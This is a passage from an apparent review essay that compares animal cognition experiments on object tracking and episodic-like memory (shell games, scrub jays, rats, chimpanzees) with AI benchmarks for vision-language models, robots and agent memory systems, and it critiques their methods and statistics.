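### Separating the choice from the walk

A psychologist who watches an ape reach for the correct cup and knock it over can still record the choice. Under the arena's pass mark, an agent that heads straight for the correct ramp and then slides off it fails, just like one that goes to the wrong ramp or spins in a corner.

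Researchers could score the choice instead, since the software records the agent's position at every step. They could count only the attempts in which the agent entered one of the three cup enclosures, and compare the share of correct choices with the one third expected by chance. Voudouris, Liu and colleagues analysed the agents' paths and choices but left those results out of their short paper. This method needs enough attempts in which the agent enters an enclosure, and the learning agents' scores on the visible cups suggest that there may be few.

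Alternatively, the agent could pick a hiding place and a separate program could walk it there. For a language model, this would remove most of the trouble with scripts. It would also remove part of what makes the agent embodied, since remembering a location while turning and climbing may be harder than naming it immediately. A fair study would run both versions and report the difference. The hand-written heuristic agent would not navigate well enough to serve as the separate program in the cup tasks, because it reached the visible ball in only 42% of them.

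*Articulated Animal AI* (2024) goes in the opposite direction by giving the agent limbs. In its hidden-object level, food moves behind a wall from one side or the other, and a barrier separates it from a hole on the opposite side. The food moves faster as the difficulty rises, which gives the agent less time to see which way it went, so a falling score would be at least as likely to reflect poor perception as poor memory. Keeping the speed constant and lengthening the wait would better test how long the agent remembers. The waits in these arenas are short. In the O-PIAAGETS tasks that Burden and colleagues used, the ball was out of sight for at most four seconds.

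Learned routes cause the opposite problem, because they let an agent pass without remembering where the object is. Now that the Testbed is public, Beyret and colleagues want anyone who uses it to disclose how they trained their agents. Disclosure can give reason to suspect a learned route, but detecting one takes further tests. Researchers could show the agent the same arena twice, with the ball dropping behind a different wall each time, and see whether its path changes. They could also take the Dreamer agent that had practised on hidden-object tasks, erase its internal state just before releasing it, and see whether it still passed a quarter of the hidden-object tasks with the rolling ball.

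## Tracking identical cups that swap places

In the arena's cup and hole tasks, the ball stays where it disappeared, so an agent only has to remember that place. In the shell game, someone hides a ball under one of several identical cups and then swaps the cups in pairs. The agent also has to update the ball's location after every swap, so it can remember perfectly where the ball was hidden and still choose the wrong cup. Barth and Call's apes followed one or two swaps well. AI researchers have run the game with as many as 128 swaps, and Cherepanov and colleagues include moving cups among their robot-arm tasks.

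Suppose a ball is under one of three identical cups, and the experimenter swaps a random pair. Two of the three possible pairs include the ball's cup, so the ball has a 1/3 chance of ending up in each of the three places, including where it started. Further random swaps don't change these odds. An agent that goes to where it last saw the ball will therefore be right one third of the time, the same as if it guessed.

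The score changes if every swap has to move the ball's cup. After one swap the last-seen place is always wrong, so the strategy scores zero. After two, the ball has returned half the time. In general, the ball can only be back at its starting place after n swaps if it was elsewhere after n − 1, and it then has an even chance of returning:

p(n) = (1 − p(n−1)) / 2

Starting from p(0) = 1, this gives 0, 1/2, 1/4, 3/8 and 5/16 for p(1) to p(5). A score of 50% on a two-swap game of this kind is therefore no evidence of tracking. A one-swap game separates the strategies, because choosing the last-seen place scores 0%, guessing scores 33% and tracking scores 100%.

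The layout of the cups also affects how well an agent can score without tracking the ball. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (Fujii and Yamakita, 2026) uses five cups in a row and swaps only neighbours. A ball at either end moves in one of the four possible swaps, and a ball anywhere else moves in two. Averaged over the five starting places, the ball stays put in 60% of single swaps. An agent that ignores the swap therefore scores 60%, while guessing scores 20%. The paper compares its agents with a no-tracking baseline that is given only the ball's starting place and the number of swaps.

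They also include games with no swaps, which test only whether the agent remembers the location. An agent that passes those but fails after one swap remembers where the ball was hidden, but either didn't see the swap properly or didn't apply it. In longer games, the agent must also apply the swaps in the right order. If the ball starts on the left, swapping left with middle and then middle with right takes it to the right, but the same swaps in reverse order take it to the middle.

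### Cups that gave the answer away

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images and video, at first seemed good at the shell game. The Perception Test, a collection of real videos, includes cup games, and Gemini-3-Pro answered 80% of them correctly. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (Liu and Lee, 2026) reports that many of these clips didn't require tracking. Some cups looked different from each other, so a model could recognize the right one at the end by its appearance. Other cups were transparent, and two of the videos ended with someone lifting the cups.

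Without these shortcuts, Gemini-3-Pro's score fell to 36% on the remaining 107 questions. It scored 31% on the 65 of these with three cups and at least one swap, where random guessing would get 33%.

Liu and Lee then built VET-Bench, a set of 50 computer-generated videos of cups and 50 of face-down playing cards. Each video shows three identical objects and five swaps, and lasts about 12 seconds. No single frame shows where the target is or which swap is under way. Each swap takes two seconds, so a model that samples one frame per second still receives two frames of each swap.

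Every existing model tested scored near chance. Gemini-3-Pro, for example, got 34% of the cup games right. With only 50 videos, a model that guesses will usually score between 20% and 46%, so the differences between these models' scores mean little.

With no swaps, most models were almost perfect. Their scores dropped sharply after one swap and soon fell to chance with more. Gemini-3-Pro and Gemini-3-Flash, however, often failed even without swaps. They identified the right cup at the start and then described swaps that never happened. When Liu and Lee asked where the ball was at the start of the video instead of the end, both models were nearly perfect, so they had not lost its starting location.

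The models' written answers suggest that much of the problem was perceptual. Kimi-K2.5 followed the last-seen-place strategy, choosing the cup that had covered the ball at the start, and justified this by falsely claiming that the cups had returned to their original positions. Gemini-3-Pro usually listed specific swaps and followed the ball through them logically, but some of the swaps it listed were wrong. A count of how many wrong answers overall named the starting cup would be useful.

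*MET-Bench* (2025), by Vanya Cohen and Raymond Mooney, presents the same shell game either as text, such as "1 swap 2", or as a picture of each swap. A model that succeeds with text and fails with pictures can update the hidden object's location but can't read the swaps from the pictures. Liu and Lee point to a similar contrast between VET-Bench and an earlier benchmark that drew arrows on the video to mark each swap. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 56% on the earlier benchmark and near chance on VET-Bench, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

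### Why some long games need more than a fixed number of layers

Liu and Lee also prove a theorem about how much computation it takes to determine from a video whether k identical objects all finish in their original order. They assume that each frame shows clearly where the objects are, and that objects move so little between frames that each has only one possible match in the next. Under these assumptions, the problem is NC1-complete for any fixed k of five or more.

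NC1 is a class of problems that circuits can solve with a number of layers that grows with the logarithm of the input's length. An NC1-complete problem is one of the hardest in the class, meaning that if circuits with a constant number of layers could solve it, such circuits could solve every other problem in the class too.

The proof first shows that the problem is in NC1. Matching objects between neighbouring frames gives one small rearrangement per step. A circuit can combine these in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 steps. Liu and Lee then show that the problem is NC1-hard by starting from a known NC1-complete problem, deciding whether a list of swaps of neighbours among five items restores the original order. They turn each swap into a short clip, so any method that could solve all the videos could solve all the lists. Asking about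 only one ball isn't fundamentally easier, because a method that could find one ball could check all five in turn.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, however long the video is. Earlier work shows that such a network, if it answers at once, can compute only what circuits in a class called TC0 can, and these also have a constant number of layers. Most theorists believe TC0 is smaller than NC1, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer that answers at once can correctly track five identical objects through every video, whatever its length.

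This theorem does not explain the VET-Bench scores. With two cups, the player only has to know whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a transformer can in principle compute in a fixed number of layers. With three cups, as in VET-Bench, or four, circuits with a constant number of layers are also enough if they have gates that can count. The theorem also doesn't rule out solving any particular short video, and the models were already failing after one swap.

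The limit also does not apply to a model that writes intermediate steps. Each step becomes part of the model's input, so the number of updates it can make in sequence grows with the length of its answer.

### Writing the path down

Molmo2, an open model, could already follow an object through a video and list its coordinates every half second. But when asked where the ball ended up, it named a cup without listing coordinates first, and did no better than chance. To remedy this, Liu and Lee trained it on 300 text examples in which a made-up list of coordinates came before the answer. Training used no videos and took three minutes on one processor. Afterwards, the model wrote out the cup's path and based its answer on the last position, and its accuracy rose to 91%.

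The remaining errors usually appeared as sudden jumps in the written path, where the model had switched to an identical neighbour, so the path also shows where tracking failed. The written path is less useful outside the videos it was designed for. In *Ask About the Right Moment* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the same model scored 33% on the 107 filtered questions about real cup games.

Newer general-purpose models do much better. Yang and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 solved 94% of VET-Bench's cup games and 96% of its card games, and that GPT-6.1 solved all of both. On the real videos, GPT-5.5 scored 68% and GPT-6.1 scored 92.5%. GPT-6.1 still scored 91% when the researchers flipped the videos left to right, which would have made memorised answers wrong whenever the ball finished on the left or right.

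Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, tested models with and without written reasoning and made the games longer. Their 50-swap game shows each swap as a separate picture from *MET-Bench*.

| Model and how it answers | Cups, 5 swaps | Cards, 5 swaps | Cups, 16 swaps | Pictures, 50 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, at once | 30% | 26% | 32% | 35% |
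| GPT-6 Sol, after reasoning | 84% | 92% | 78% | 97% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, after reasoning | 96% | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Molmo2, after writing the path | 92% | 90% | 70% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-4B trained on the game, at once | 100% | 100% | 37% | 38% |
| The same model with recurrence, at once | 100% | 100% | 91% | 99% |

The two rows for GPT-6 Sol are the clearest evidence that written steps matter, since the same model goes from chance to 84% or more on the short games when it writes out its steps. Written steps aren't enough by themselves, because Gemini-3-Pro also reasoned at length and scored near chance. GPT-6 Sol made fewer mistakes with 50 pictured swaps than with 16 filmed ones, so its remaining errors probably come more from misperceiving the swaps than from losing track of the ball. Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, seems to lose track in long games even when the swaps are easier to see,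 since it scored 98% with ten pictured swaps and 40% with 50.

A model can also fail to use a correct record. Yang and colleagues used a separate program to track each cup. They asked a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which cup the ball was under just after it was hidden, then told it in text where that cup ended up. With this description, the model answered every VET-Bench question correctly. When they also showed it the shuffling, its accuracy on the cup games fell to 38%, because it relied on its own mistaken reading of the video.

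### Tracking without writing

Liu and Lee had also trained a small model to answer without writing intermediate steps, and it was still at chance after 60 passes through 500 videos. They took this as practical support for the need for those steps, but the table shows that a trained Qwen3.5-4B can solve the five-swap games with a one-word answer. Ye and colleagues used a different model and more varied data, but the important difference is probably that they made the model name the ball's position throughout each training video. When they removed this from their best design, the model also stayed at chance. The earlier failure is therefore better evidence that the game is hard to learn from final answers than that a transformer can't compute the solution.

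The trained model still failed on longer games. To find out why, Ye and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the ball's position from the activity of each layer. With roughly every two additional swaps, the position first became readable one attention layer deeper. After about ten swaps, the classifiers couldn't read it from any of the model's eight attention layers. The theorem doesn't require this limit for only three cups, but the network learned a solution that has it.

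They then changed the attention layers so that each could read its own earlier outputs. This recurrence lets the network keep updating the position in one place instead of passing it to deeper and deeper layers. Throughout games of 100 swaps, the position was readable after the fourth attention layer. Accuracy was 99% at 50 swaps and 84% at 100, although the training games had at most 30 swaps.

Ye and colleagues also copied the recurrent memory from one game into another halfway through, and 98% of the later answers switched to match the game the memory came from. This is much stronger evidence than a high score would be that the memory held the ball's location and that the model relied on it.

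After both versions were trained on the Perception Test's general questions, the recurrent one was somewhat better at judging the state of things after an action, but 7.7 points worse at recalling the order of events. A memory that keeps replacing the ball's old position with its new one works well for the shell game, but makes it hard to recall where the ball was before.

In Fujii and Yamakita's five-cup game, small networks receive the cups' coordinates and output a place to reach, so they don't need to see the cups. Over games of up to 16 swaps, a standard design called Mamba-3 averaged 43% with one block of layers, 58% with two and 75% with four. With one block and an added update that can represent the order of swaps, it scored 100%, including in games of up to 32 swaps that it had not trained on. When the swaps came at irregular intervals, this version still chose correctly in 88% of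 games with 128 swaps, while three other designs fell to between 21% and 24%. Another design made errors even in games without swaps, so its poor results may have come partly from failing to retain the location at all.

### A robot that reaches for the old place

A model can process a recording slowly, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote about 1,000 tokens for each short video. But a robot has to track the cups as fast as the person moves them, and then pick one up.

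Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Visual Memory for Generative World-Action Models*, compared four ways of handling a robot's past images. All four versions used the same underlying model, which predicts future video and the robot's movements together, and all received the current image. The no-history version received no other images. The window version also received the first image and up to seven recent ones. The full-history version received every earlier image, sampled once or twice a second. The streaming version received the first image and a readout from a fixed-size memory, which it updated with each new sample.

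The first tests used six simulated memory tasks, with 50 attempts at each. In one, Cover Blocks, the robot covers three coloured blocks with identical cups and then uncovers them in a set colour order.

| Version | Cover Blocks, out of 50 | Other five tasks, out of 250 | All six tasks | Real shell game, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 12 | 11 | 7.7% | 6 |
| Window | 39 | 16 | 18.3% | 17 |
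| Full history | 35 | 15 | 16.7% | 18 |
| Streaming | 49 | 15 | 21.3% | 18 |

The streaming version's lead comes entirely from Cover Blocks. On the other five tasks combined, it did no better than the window or full-history versions, and no version succeeded often. In Cover Blocks, the cups stay over their blocks until the robot lifts them, so the robot doesn't have to track a swap. The result therefore shows better memory only for what is under each cup.

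The shell game, described in an appendix, uses a real two-armed robot. A person covers a red block with one of three identical blue cups and then swaps two of the cups by sliding them. The robot has to lift the cup covering the block and set it down beside the block. The version without any history succeeded in six of 20 trials, about what guessing would give. The three versions with a memory succeeded in 17 or 18.

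They failed seven times in total, and each time the robot lifted the cup standing where the block had originally been. If it had lost track completely and picked one of the two wrong cups at random each time, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 128. The robot evidently remembered where the block had gone and acted as though the swap had not happened.

The success rates make updating look slightly easier than it was. If the person chose the pair at random, the block's cup stayed put in about a third of the trials, and going to the old place was correct. Two or three failures in the remaining 13 or so trials, which did require an update, would be a failure rate of roughly 15% to 23%. Each trial had only one swap, so the test also doesn't measure the ability to combine several swaps.

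The robot may have missed the swap, or it may have recorded it and not used it. *MemoryWAM* (2026) reports a similar game in which a robot that kept its full history took so long to compute each action that it missed swaps. It succeeded in 13 of 20 trials, compared with 18 of 20 for a robot with a compressed memory. Zhang and colleagues could check for this by seeing whether the images sampled in their seven failed trials show the cups moving. The streaming memory looks things up partly by their position in the image, which might favour the old place, but the other two versions made the same error without that feature.

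A related test shows that the robot can choose an outdated place even when its record is complete. The person hid the block under one cup, revealed it, and hid it under another. The streaming version chose correctly in all 20 trials, the window version in 11 and the full-history version in 8. Whenever the window and full-history versions failed, the robot lifted the first cup. This resembles the A-not-B error in babies but may have a simpler cause. The training demonstrations came from a task with one hiding per episode, so the robot could have learned to choose the first cup that covered the block. Adding demonstrations with two hidings would test this.

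The researchers also disrupted the robot's posture, much as Harlow did with primates. In the task with a single hiding and no swap, they pushed the arm towards a wrong cup and let go. The streaming version recovered and succeeded in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 14 for the full-history version and 12 for the window version. Whenever the robot chose wrongly, it chose the cup beside the displaced arm. They did not push the arm in the shell game, where a push just after the swap would show whether the robot had relied on its arm drifting along with the right cup.

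## Remembering what happened, where and when

In the shell game, an agent only needs to know where the ball is now. Other choices depend on a particular past event. A bird that buried one worm last week and another this morning should dig up the second, because the first has rotted. To do that, it needs some record of what it buried, where and when.

People remember what happened, where and when through episodic memory. The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the term in 1972 for memory of dated personal events, as distinct from semantic memory, or general knowledge. He later added that people consciously relive the events they recall, and nobody knows how to test for that in an animal that can't talk. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson therefore coined the term "episodic-like memory" for cases where a subject's behaviour is evidence that it remembers what happened, where and when as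 one event, whether or not it consciously recalls that event.

### Worms that rot

In 1998, Clayton and Dickinson published their best-known experiment, which used scrub jays. These birds bury food and come back for it later, and they prefer wax worms to peanuts. During training, one group of jays found that peanuts never went bad, while buried worms were still good after four hours but had gone bad after 124.

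A jay buried worms on one side of a tray and peanuts on the other, 120 hours apart. Four hours after burying the second food, it could search both sides. Crystal explains in *Animal Models of Episodic Memory* that the order of the foods varied, so the fresh food was sometimes worms and sometimes peanuts.

| Order of burying | Age of worms | Age of peanuts | Better side to search |
|---|---|---|---|
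| Peanuts, then worms | 4 hours | 124 hours | Worms |
| Worms, then peanuts | 124 hours | 4 hours | Peanuts |

On test trials, the experimenters removed the food before the jays searched, so the birds could not smell which side held good worms. The jays searched the worm side much more when the worms were four hours old than when they were 124 hours old.

A jay could choose correctly in both rows of the table by always searching the side it had used last. To check whether jays do this naturally, Clayton and Dickinson gave a second group fresh worms every time, so these birds never learned that worms rot. This group kept searching for worms even after 124 hours. So jays don't naturally prefer their most recent hiding places, and they still remember where they put worms after five days. But the first group could have learned from its rewards to search the side it had used last.

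A later experiment made such rules harder to use by adding a third food and a third delay. The jays now faced six combinations of food and delay, and they adjusted their searches correctly.

Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, set out three criteria for this kind of test. The first, content, requires the animal to recall what happened, where and when. The second, structure, requires it to store all three together as a single memory. Jays met this criterion by searching correctly when two memories shared the same food and place and differed only in time. The third, flexibility, requires the animal to use the memory in ways that were not fixed when it formed. Jays that had already buried a food changed where they searched after learning how quickly it spoiled. Researchers have since tested many other species, including rodents, primates and cuttlefish,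 but Davies and Clayton note that most of these studies address only content.

### When, or how long ago?

Knowing that a parcel came at nine o'clock is different from knowing that it came about three hours ago. The jays' choices fit either kind of knowledge. William Roberts and colleagues argued in 2008 (quoted in Bownds, 2008) that an animal might track elapsed time with an internal timer, its own behaviour or the strength of a fading memory. A jay relying on memory strength could learn not to dig for worms once its memory of burying them had weakened.

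Roberts and colleagues tested this with rats in a maze where most of the food was ordinary pellets but one arm held cheese. When the rats returned later, the cheese was sometimes there again. For one group, this depended on the time of day when the rat had first found it; for another, on how long ago that was; and for a third, on both. Only the two groups that could use elapsed time learned when to go back, so Roberts and colleagues concluded that rats know how long ago something happened but not when.

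Zhou (2009), in *Episodic-Like Memory*, suggests another explanation. Rats may prefer to rely on elapsed time when it varies, and so fail to learn about a less obvious cue. The group that needed to use the time of day also experienced short and long delays, which did not help them predict the cheese and may have distracted them.

Zhou and her supervisor, Jonathon Crystal, therefore kept the delay constant. Sixteen rats visited an eight-arm maze at either 7 a.m. or 1 p.m. Each rat first entered four randomly chosen arms, one of which held chocolate. About two minutes later it returned to the maze with all eight arms open. The chocolate arm was refilled only in the morning for half the rats and only in the afternoon for the other half. The rats went back to that arm more often when it was due to be refilled. A fading memory cannot explain this, because it would have faded equally in both cases.

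Three further experiments tested other ways of getting this right:

- The lights normally came on at 6 a.m., so the rats might have been timing the hours since then. Zhou and Crystal turned the lights on at midnight and tested the rats at 7 a.m., seven hours later, which was the usual gap before an afternoon session. The rats behaved as they did in the morning.
- The rats might have been going by the time of the second visit. Zhou and Crystal delayed it by seven hours, to 2 p.m. or 8 p.m., when the rats had never been tested. From the first such trials, the rats still returned to the chocolate more often when the time of the first visit meant a refill.
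- Finally, the first visit was at 1 p.m. and the second at 2 p.m. In the previous experiment, a 2 p.m. visit had always followed a 7 a.m. one. The rats behaved as they usually did after a first visit at 1 p.m.

This is good evidence that the time of the first visit mattered, but weaker evidence that the rats remembered that time. Before the lighting test, they had been through 97 sessions with the same rule. A rat that found chocolate in the morning could have decided immediately that the arm was worth another visit, then remembered only that decision. It would pass all four experiments without recalling when it had eaten.

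Kunčická, Krajčovič and colleagues (2024), in *Neuroscientist's Behavioral Toolbox for Studying Episodic-Like Memory*, point out that animals can also use hunger to judge time. Hunger would have been an unreliable cue here because the rats got their main meal after each day's session, and morning and afternoon sessions came in random order. A rat could therefore arrive about 24 hours after its last meal at either time of day.

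In another experiment by Crystal's group, fading and memory for an event would lead to different choices. Rats earned food by choosing any odour that was new to the room they were in. For example, a rat might smell strawberry in room A, then strawberry followed by blueberry in room B, and then return to room A to choose between them. Blueberry is correct because it has never appeared in room A. But the rat smelled blueberry more recently, so a rat that avoided the more familiar odour would choose strawberry. On the first trials of this kind, before any feedback, the rats chose correctly 80% of the time. They must have linked each odour to a room, though not necessarily to a time.

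Time seems to be the hardest part for other animals too. *The function of episodic memory in animals* (Healy, Hurly and colleagues, 2024) describes wild hummingbirds that learned to feed from one artificial flower in the morning and another in the afternoon. They most often made mistakes about the time of day, and were slow to correct them.

The hummingbirds could also rely on a fixed timetable, which is closer to general knowledge than to memory of an event. Schnell, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Episodic-like memory is preserved with age in cuttlefish*, tested these two kinds of memory separately. In one task, breakfast, lunch and dinner each had a place that stayed the same every day. In the other, the places changed daily, and a cuttlefish's favourite prey returned to its place three hours after the first meal but not after one hour. The experimenters put the prey in the water only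 after the animal had chosen a place, so it could not find the prey by sight or smell. Cuttlefish learned both tasks. But the second depended on how long ago they had eaten, so they could have judged when to go back by how much their memory of the meal had faded.

### The chimpanzees' favourite cups

In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) Fail a What-Where-When Task but Find Rewards*, Dekleva, Dufour and colleagues (2011) adapted the jay experiment with three foods and three delays. A chimpanzee watched someone hide two foods in two of four cups, then chose one cup 15 minutes, one hour or five hours later. One food was always red pepper, which never disappeared. The other was either apple sauce, which was gone by one hour, or yoghurt, which was gone by five. Six chimpanzees had learned when each food disappeared. Two control animals had learned that no food disappeared, which remained true when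 they were tested.

None of the eight reliably chose the best available food. None reliably chose a cup that had been filled, even after 15 minutes. Most had favourite cups, and in the second half of the study they tended to choose cups where they had found food in the first half. A chimpanzee called Claus chose the same cup on all 29 of his trials in the second half and found food 12 times.

Dekleva and colleagues say this strategy yielded a fair amount of food, but guessing would have yielded almost as much. For Claus's group, both foods were still there in three of the six combinations and only the pepper in the other three. On average, 1.5 of the four cups held food, so a cup picked at random would contain food about 37.5% of the time, compared with Claus's rate of 41%. He had little reason to abandon a habit that fed him this often, and the chimpanzees ate almost everything they found,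 including the pepper, which they liked less than the other foods.

The failure is therefore poor evidence that chimpanzees lack episodic-like memory. With no delay, they chose the preferred food about 82% of the time, so they understood how to choose. But they failed to show memory even for what was where, so the study provides almost no evidence about whether they can remember when something happened.

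### A question the animal did not expect

All these animals had been trained for the test, so they had a reason to note the important facts in advance. Researchers can remove that reason by asking about something that did not seem to matter at the time. Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, compares this to asking a student what they had for dinner last night. A student who always has pizza on Mondays can answer from general knowledge, but most students have to think back to the meal.

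An animal first needs a way to report what it remembers. In a 1979 experiment by W. S. Maki, which Zentall describes, pigeons learned to peck a red light if they had just eaten and a green one if they had not. In a separate task, they learned that pecking vertical lines brought food and pecking horizontal lines did not. On occasional probe trials, the red and green lights appeared unexpectedly after the lines and the food or its absence. The pigeons pecked the correct light more than 66% of the time.

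The pigeons might have answered based on the outcome that usually followed the lines. To test this, Maki sometimes reversed the outcomes, giving food after horizontal lines and none after vertical ones. A pigeon relying on the lines would have been wrong on these trials, but accuracy rose above 80%, perhaps because the surprise made the outcome more memorable. In later versions by Zentall and colleagues, pigeons reported whether they had just pecked, or which side they had pecked on, even though the side had been irrelevant to the task.

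These questions came almost immediately, so a pigeon may not have needed to think back. It could have answered from the taste of food still in its mouth, much as Hunter's dogs could find the right box by continuing to face it.

An experiment with rats provides some evidence against this kind of explanation. Crystal and colleagues used part of a radial maze to teach rats to turn one way after finding food and the other way after finding none. In the rest of the maze, the rats only foraged. One day, after a rat foraged there, the experimenters opened the two arms it had learned to choose between. Each of ten rats took this test once after finding food and once after finding none, and the rats chose about as accurately as in training.

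The experimenters then repeated the no-food question after numbing part of the hippocampus, a brain region that people need for episodic memory. Accuracy fell on this question but not on the one the rats had trained on, although they had found no food in that case either. If the rats had been judging by whether their mouths were empty, both questions should have been equally easy.

Dogs can learn a command to repeat whatever they have just done. Normally, an owner asks for an action and then for a repeat, so the dog has good reason to keep the action in mind. *Mental representation and episodic-like memory of own actions in dogs* describes giving the repeat command after the dogs' spontaneous actions to address this problem. Davies and Clayton count dogs among the species that have recalled their own behaviour in tests of this kind.

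Animals that are asked the same unexpected question several times come to expect it, and Kunčická and colleagues warn that they may start memorising the answer. Asking only once avoids this, but then each animal gives a single answer with a 50% chance of being right by luck, so the result is better evidence about the group than about any one animal.

Zentall thinks that answering an unexpected question is better evidence of episodic memory than remembering what happened, where and when. He knows that the Declaration of Independence was signed in Philadelphia on 4 July 1776, but he has no memory of the event. He can also vividly remember meeting someone without knowing where or when. He sees growing evidence that several species can answer unexpected questions, though he accepts that familiarity may have helped the pigeons.

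Zentall is most impressed by rats that learned to pick the third-last odour in a list of unpredictable length. The rats later came across four odours while foraging and, when unexpectedly tested, they all picked the third-last. He argues that they must have replayed the list, because they could not know in advance which odour would be third from the end.

That may be right, but a rat could also learn how faded its memory of the third-last odour usually is. The result held after a 15-minute delay, but the rats had trained with that delay too, so they could have learned how faded the memory is after 15 minutes. Zentall puts more weight on an intervening task in a different setting, which should have disrupted such a cue. Healy and colleagues are more cautious about the field as a whole, and say that researchers agree on few cases of episodic memory in animals.

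### A memory system modelled on the jay

Language-model agents that work for weeks have a problem similar to the jay's. A user's job may stay the same for years, while the room for this morning's meeting is useless by the afternoon. Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues (2026), in *Caching for the Future*, built a memory store called ScrubJay-MEM that tries to allow for this. When the agent saves a fact, a language model estimates how perishable it is. The fact's usefulness then decays according to

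U = V · exp(−π · t / τ)

Here V is the fact's starting value, t is its age, π is its perishability from 0 to 1, and τ is the period over which it should be useful. To select a memory to retrieve, the store combines U with how well the fact matches the question and the current task.

If the language model is unavailable, a simple keyword rule sets π and τ. A fact containing "today" gets a π of 0.9 and a τ of two hours. General facts, such as a user's occupation, get a π of about 0.1 and a τ of 45 days. The following results are for the jays' two delays, with a starting value of 1.

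| Age of the fact | "Today's meeting is in room 4" | "The user is an architect" |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.17 | 0.9996 |
| 124 hours | Practically 0 | 0.99 |

At the end of a session, the store deletes facts whose usefulness has fallen to 0.05 or below, unless they are closely linked to other facts. The fact about the meeting room reaches that threshold after about 6.7 hours, and the fact about the occupation after 3.7 years.

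To test the system, Bhandari and colleagues created the Temporal Generalization Test. It has 1,320 questions about 20 sets of 96 invented facts, divided equally into four classes from fleeting to stable. Each question comes 0–1, 3–5, 8–12, 20–25 or 40–60 sessions after the agent stores the fact. An answer counts as correct only if it gives the right fact and treats it correctly as current or out of date.

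The 8–12 and 40–60 session intervals are held out, so no system may use them for calibration. The idea comes from jays that learned how food decayed at some delays and then chose sensibly at a delay in between. But the version of ScrubJay-MEM that Bhandari and colleagues tested has fixed weights and gets its decay rates from a language model or keywords. They describe no step in which it learns from the other three intervals, so the held-out ones seem no newer to it than the rest.

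### What the +0.108 means

The main result is a score called the Generalization Gap. It compares accuracy at the held-out middle interval with accuracy at its two neighbours:

gap = accuracy at 3–5 + accuracy at 20–25 − 2 × accuracy at 8–12

ScrubJay-MEM scored +0.108. When the researchers removed its decay formula, the score fell to +0.019. They interpret a positive score as good generalisation, which they attribute to decay rates tailored to each kind of fact.

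Under the formula as printed, a positive score means the opposite, that accuracy drops at the held-out interval. If a system is right 40% of the time at both neighbouring intervals and 30% of the time at the held-out interval between them, its gap is 0.4 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.3 = +0.2. Elsewhere, Bhandari and colleagues describe negative scores as dips, so the formula may have its sign reversed. Until they clarify which is right, ScrubJay-MEM's score of +0.108 could mean that its accuracy at the held-out interval was 5.4 percentage points above or below its average at the neighbouring intervals.

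The result is weak whether its sign is positive or negative. The test has 240 questions at the middle interval, so 5.4 points is about 13 questions. If the questions are independent, a system with no true gap would score at least 0.108 away from zero about 15% of the time. Bhandari and colleagues report only one run. A control that answered at random scored +0.071, and a language model with no access to the stored facts scored +0.181. They dismiss the language model's score as a side effect of low accuracy, but it gave the right fact more often than ScrubJay-MEM did (44.4% versus 39.8%).

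| System | Fact and currency both right | Currency right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 28.6% | 84.1% | +0.071 |
| Language model without the stored facts | 44.4% | 95.2% | +0.181 |
| ScrubJay-MEM without decay | 35.8% | 82.3% | +0.019 |
| ScrubJay-MEM | 37.1% | 82.3% | +0.108 |
| Language model shown facts with their ages | 67.2% | 90.7% | −0.018 |

Overall accuracy is a more serious problem. A system that found every fact and assumed they were all still true would score 63.6%, and Bhandari and colleagues say no system below that level deserves credit for its combined score. ScrubJay-MEM scored 37.1%. The best system simply showed a language model the retrieved facts with their ages and advice about which kinds go out of date.

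Removing the decay formula also did not change ScrubJay-MEM's accuracy about whether facts were current, which stayed at 82.3%. This is not very surprising, because the system answers by returning the text of a stored memory. It can rank an old fact lower, but it cannot indicate that the fact is out of date.

Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. The test uses invented facts built from templates, and its four classes closely resemble the categories built into ScrubJay-MEM. On a separate test about the order of events in long stories, ScrubJay-MEM beat five other memory systems when all of them used a small language model, but plain retrieval did better than ScrubJay-MEM with a larger one. ScrubJay-MEM also did badly on tasks that required keeping old facts visible alongside newer ones. Bhandari and colleagues warn that it could silently delete medical or safety information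 that it wrongly labelled as short-lived.

### A date or a shelf life?

The test mostly measures whether a system can judge how quickly a kind of fact expires. Facts in the two less stable classes are current for up to five sessions and out of date from the eighth onwards, while facts in the two more stable classes never expire. Except for a few deliberately outdated facts early on, a system could identify every current fact by sorting facts into two groups and treating the less stable ones as out of date once they were more than about six sessions old. It would need each fact's age, which the computer's clock supplies.

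The decay formula also uses only elapsed time, much like the fading memory that Roberts and colleagues proposed as a simpler explanation for the jays' behavior. In Zhou and Crystal's maze, where the delay was always two minutes, the formula would give the chocolate the same value in the morning as in the afternoon. The agent could still solve the problem by reading the stored timestamp instead.

The jay experiments suggest better tests. To test structure, researchers could store two facts with the same content and setting but different dates, then ask a question whose answer depends on which came first. To test flexibility, they could wait until the agent has stored a fact, then tell it that this office changes its meeting rooms only once a year. ScrubJay-MEM has a mechanism for revising decay rates when it gets such information, but its developers did not test the mechanism's contribution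 separately. Because the rule is unusual, this test would also show whether the agent can learn how long something lasts, as the jays did, or just relies on what language models already know about meetings.

### Asking an agent after its record has been summarised

An unexpected question would be especially useful for testing an agent that has gone through compaction, because the agent or a separate program has to choose what to keep in the summary before the question is asked. Researchers could have a household robot tidy a kitchen, let compaction take place, and only then ask which of two identical drawers it opened first.

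The detail has to be random, because a robot that was making tea could work out that it had probably opened the fridge, just as Zentall's student could work out that Monday meant pizza. The robot should also be somewhere else when it is asked, so that it can't look at the drawers for clues. A copy of the agent that never saw the kitchen should get the same question, to show how often a guess is right.

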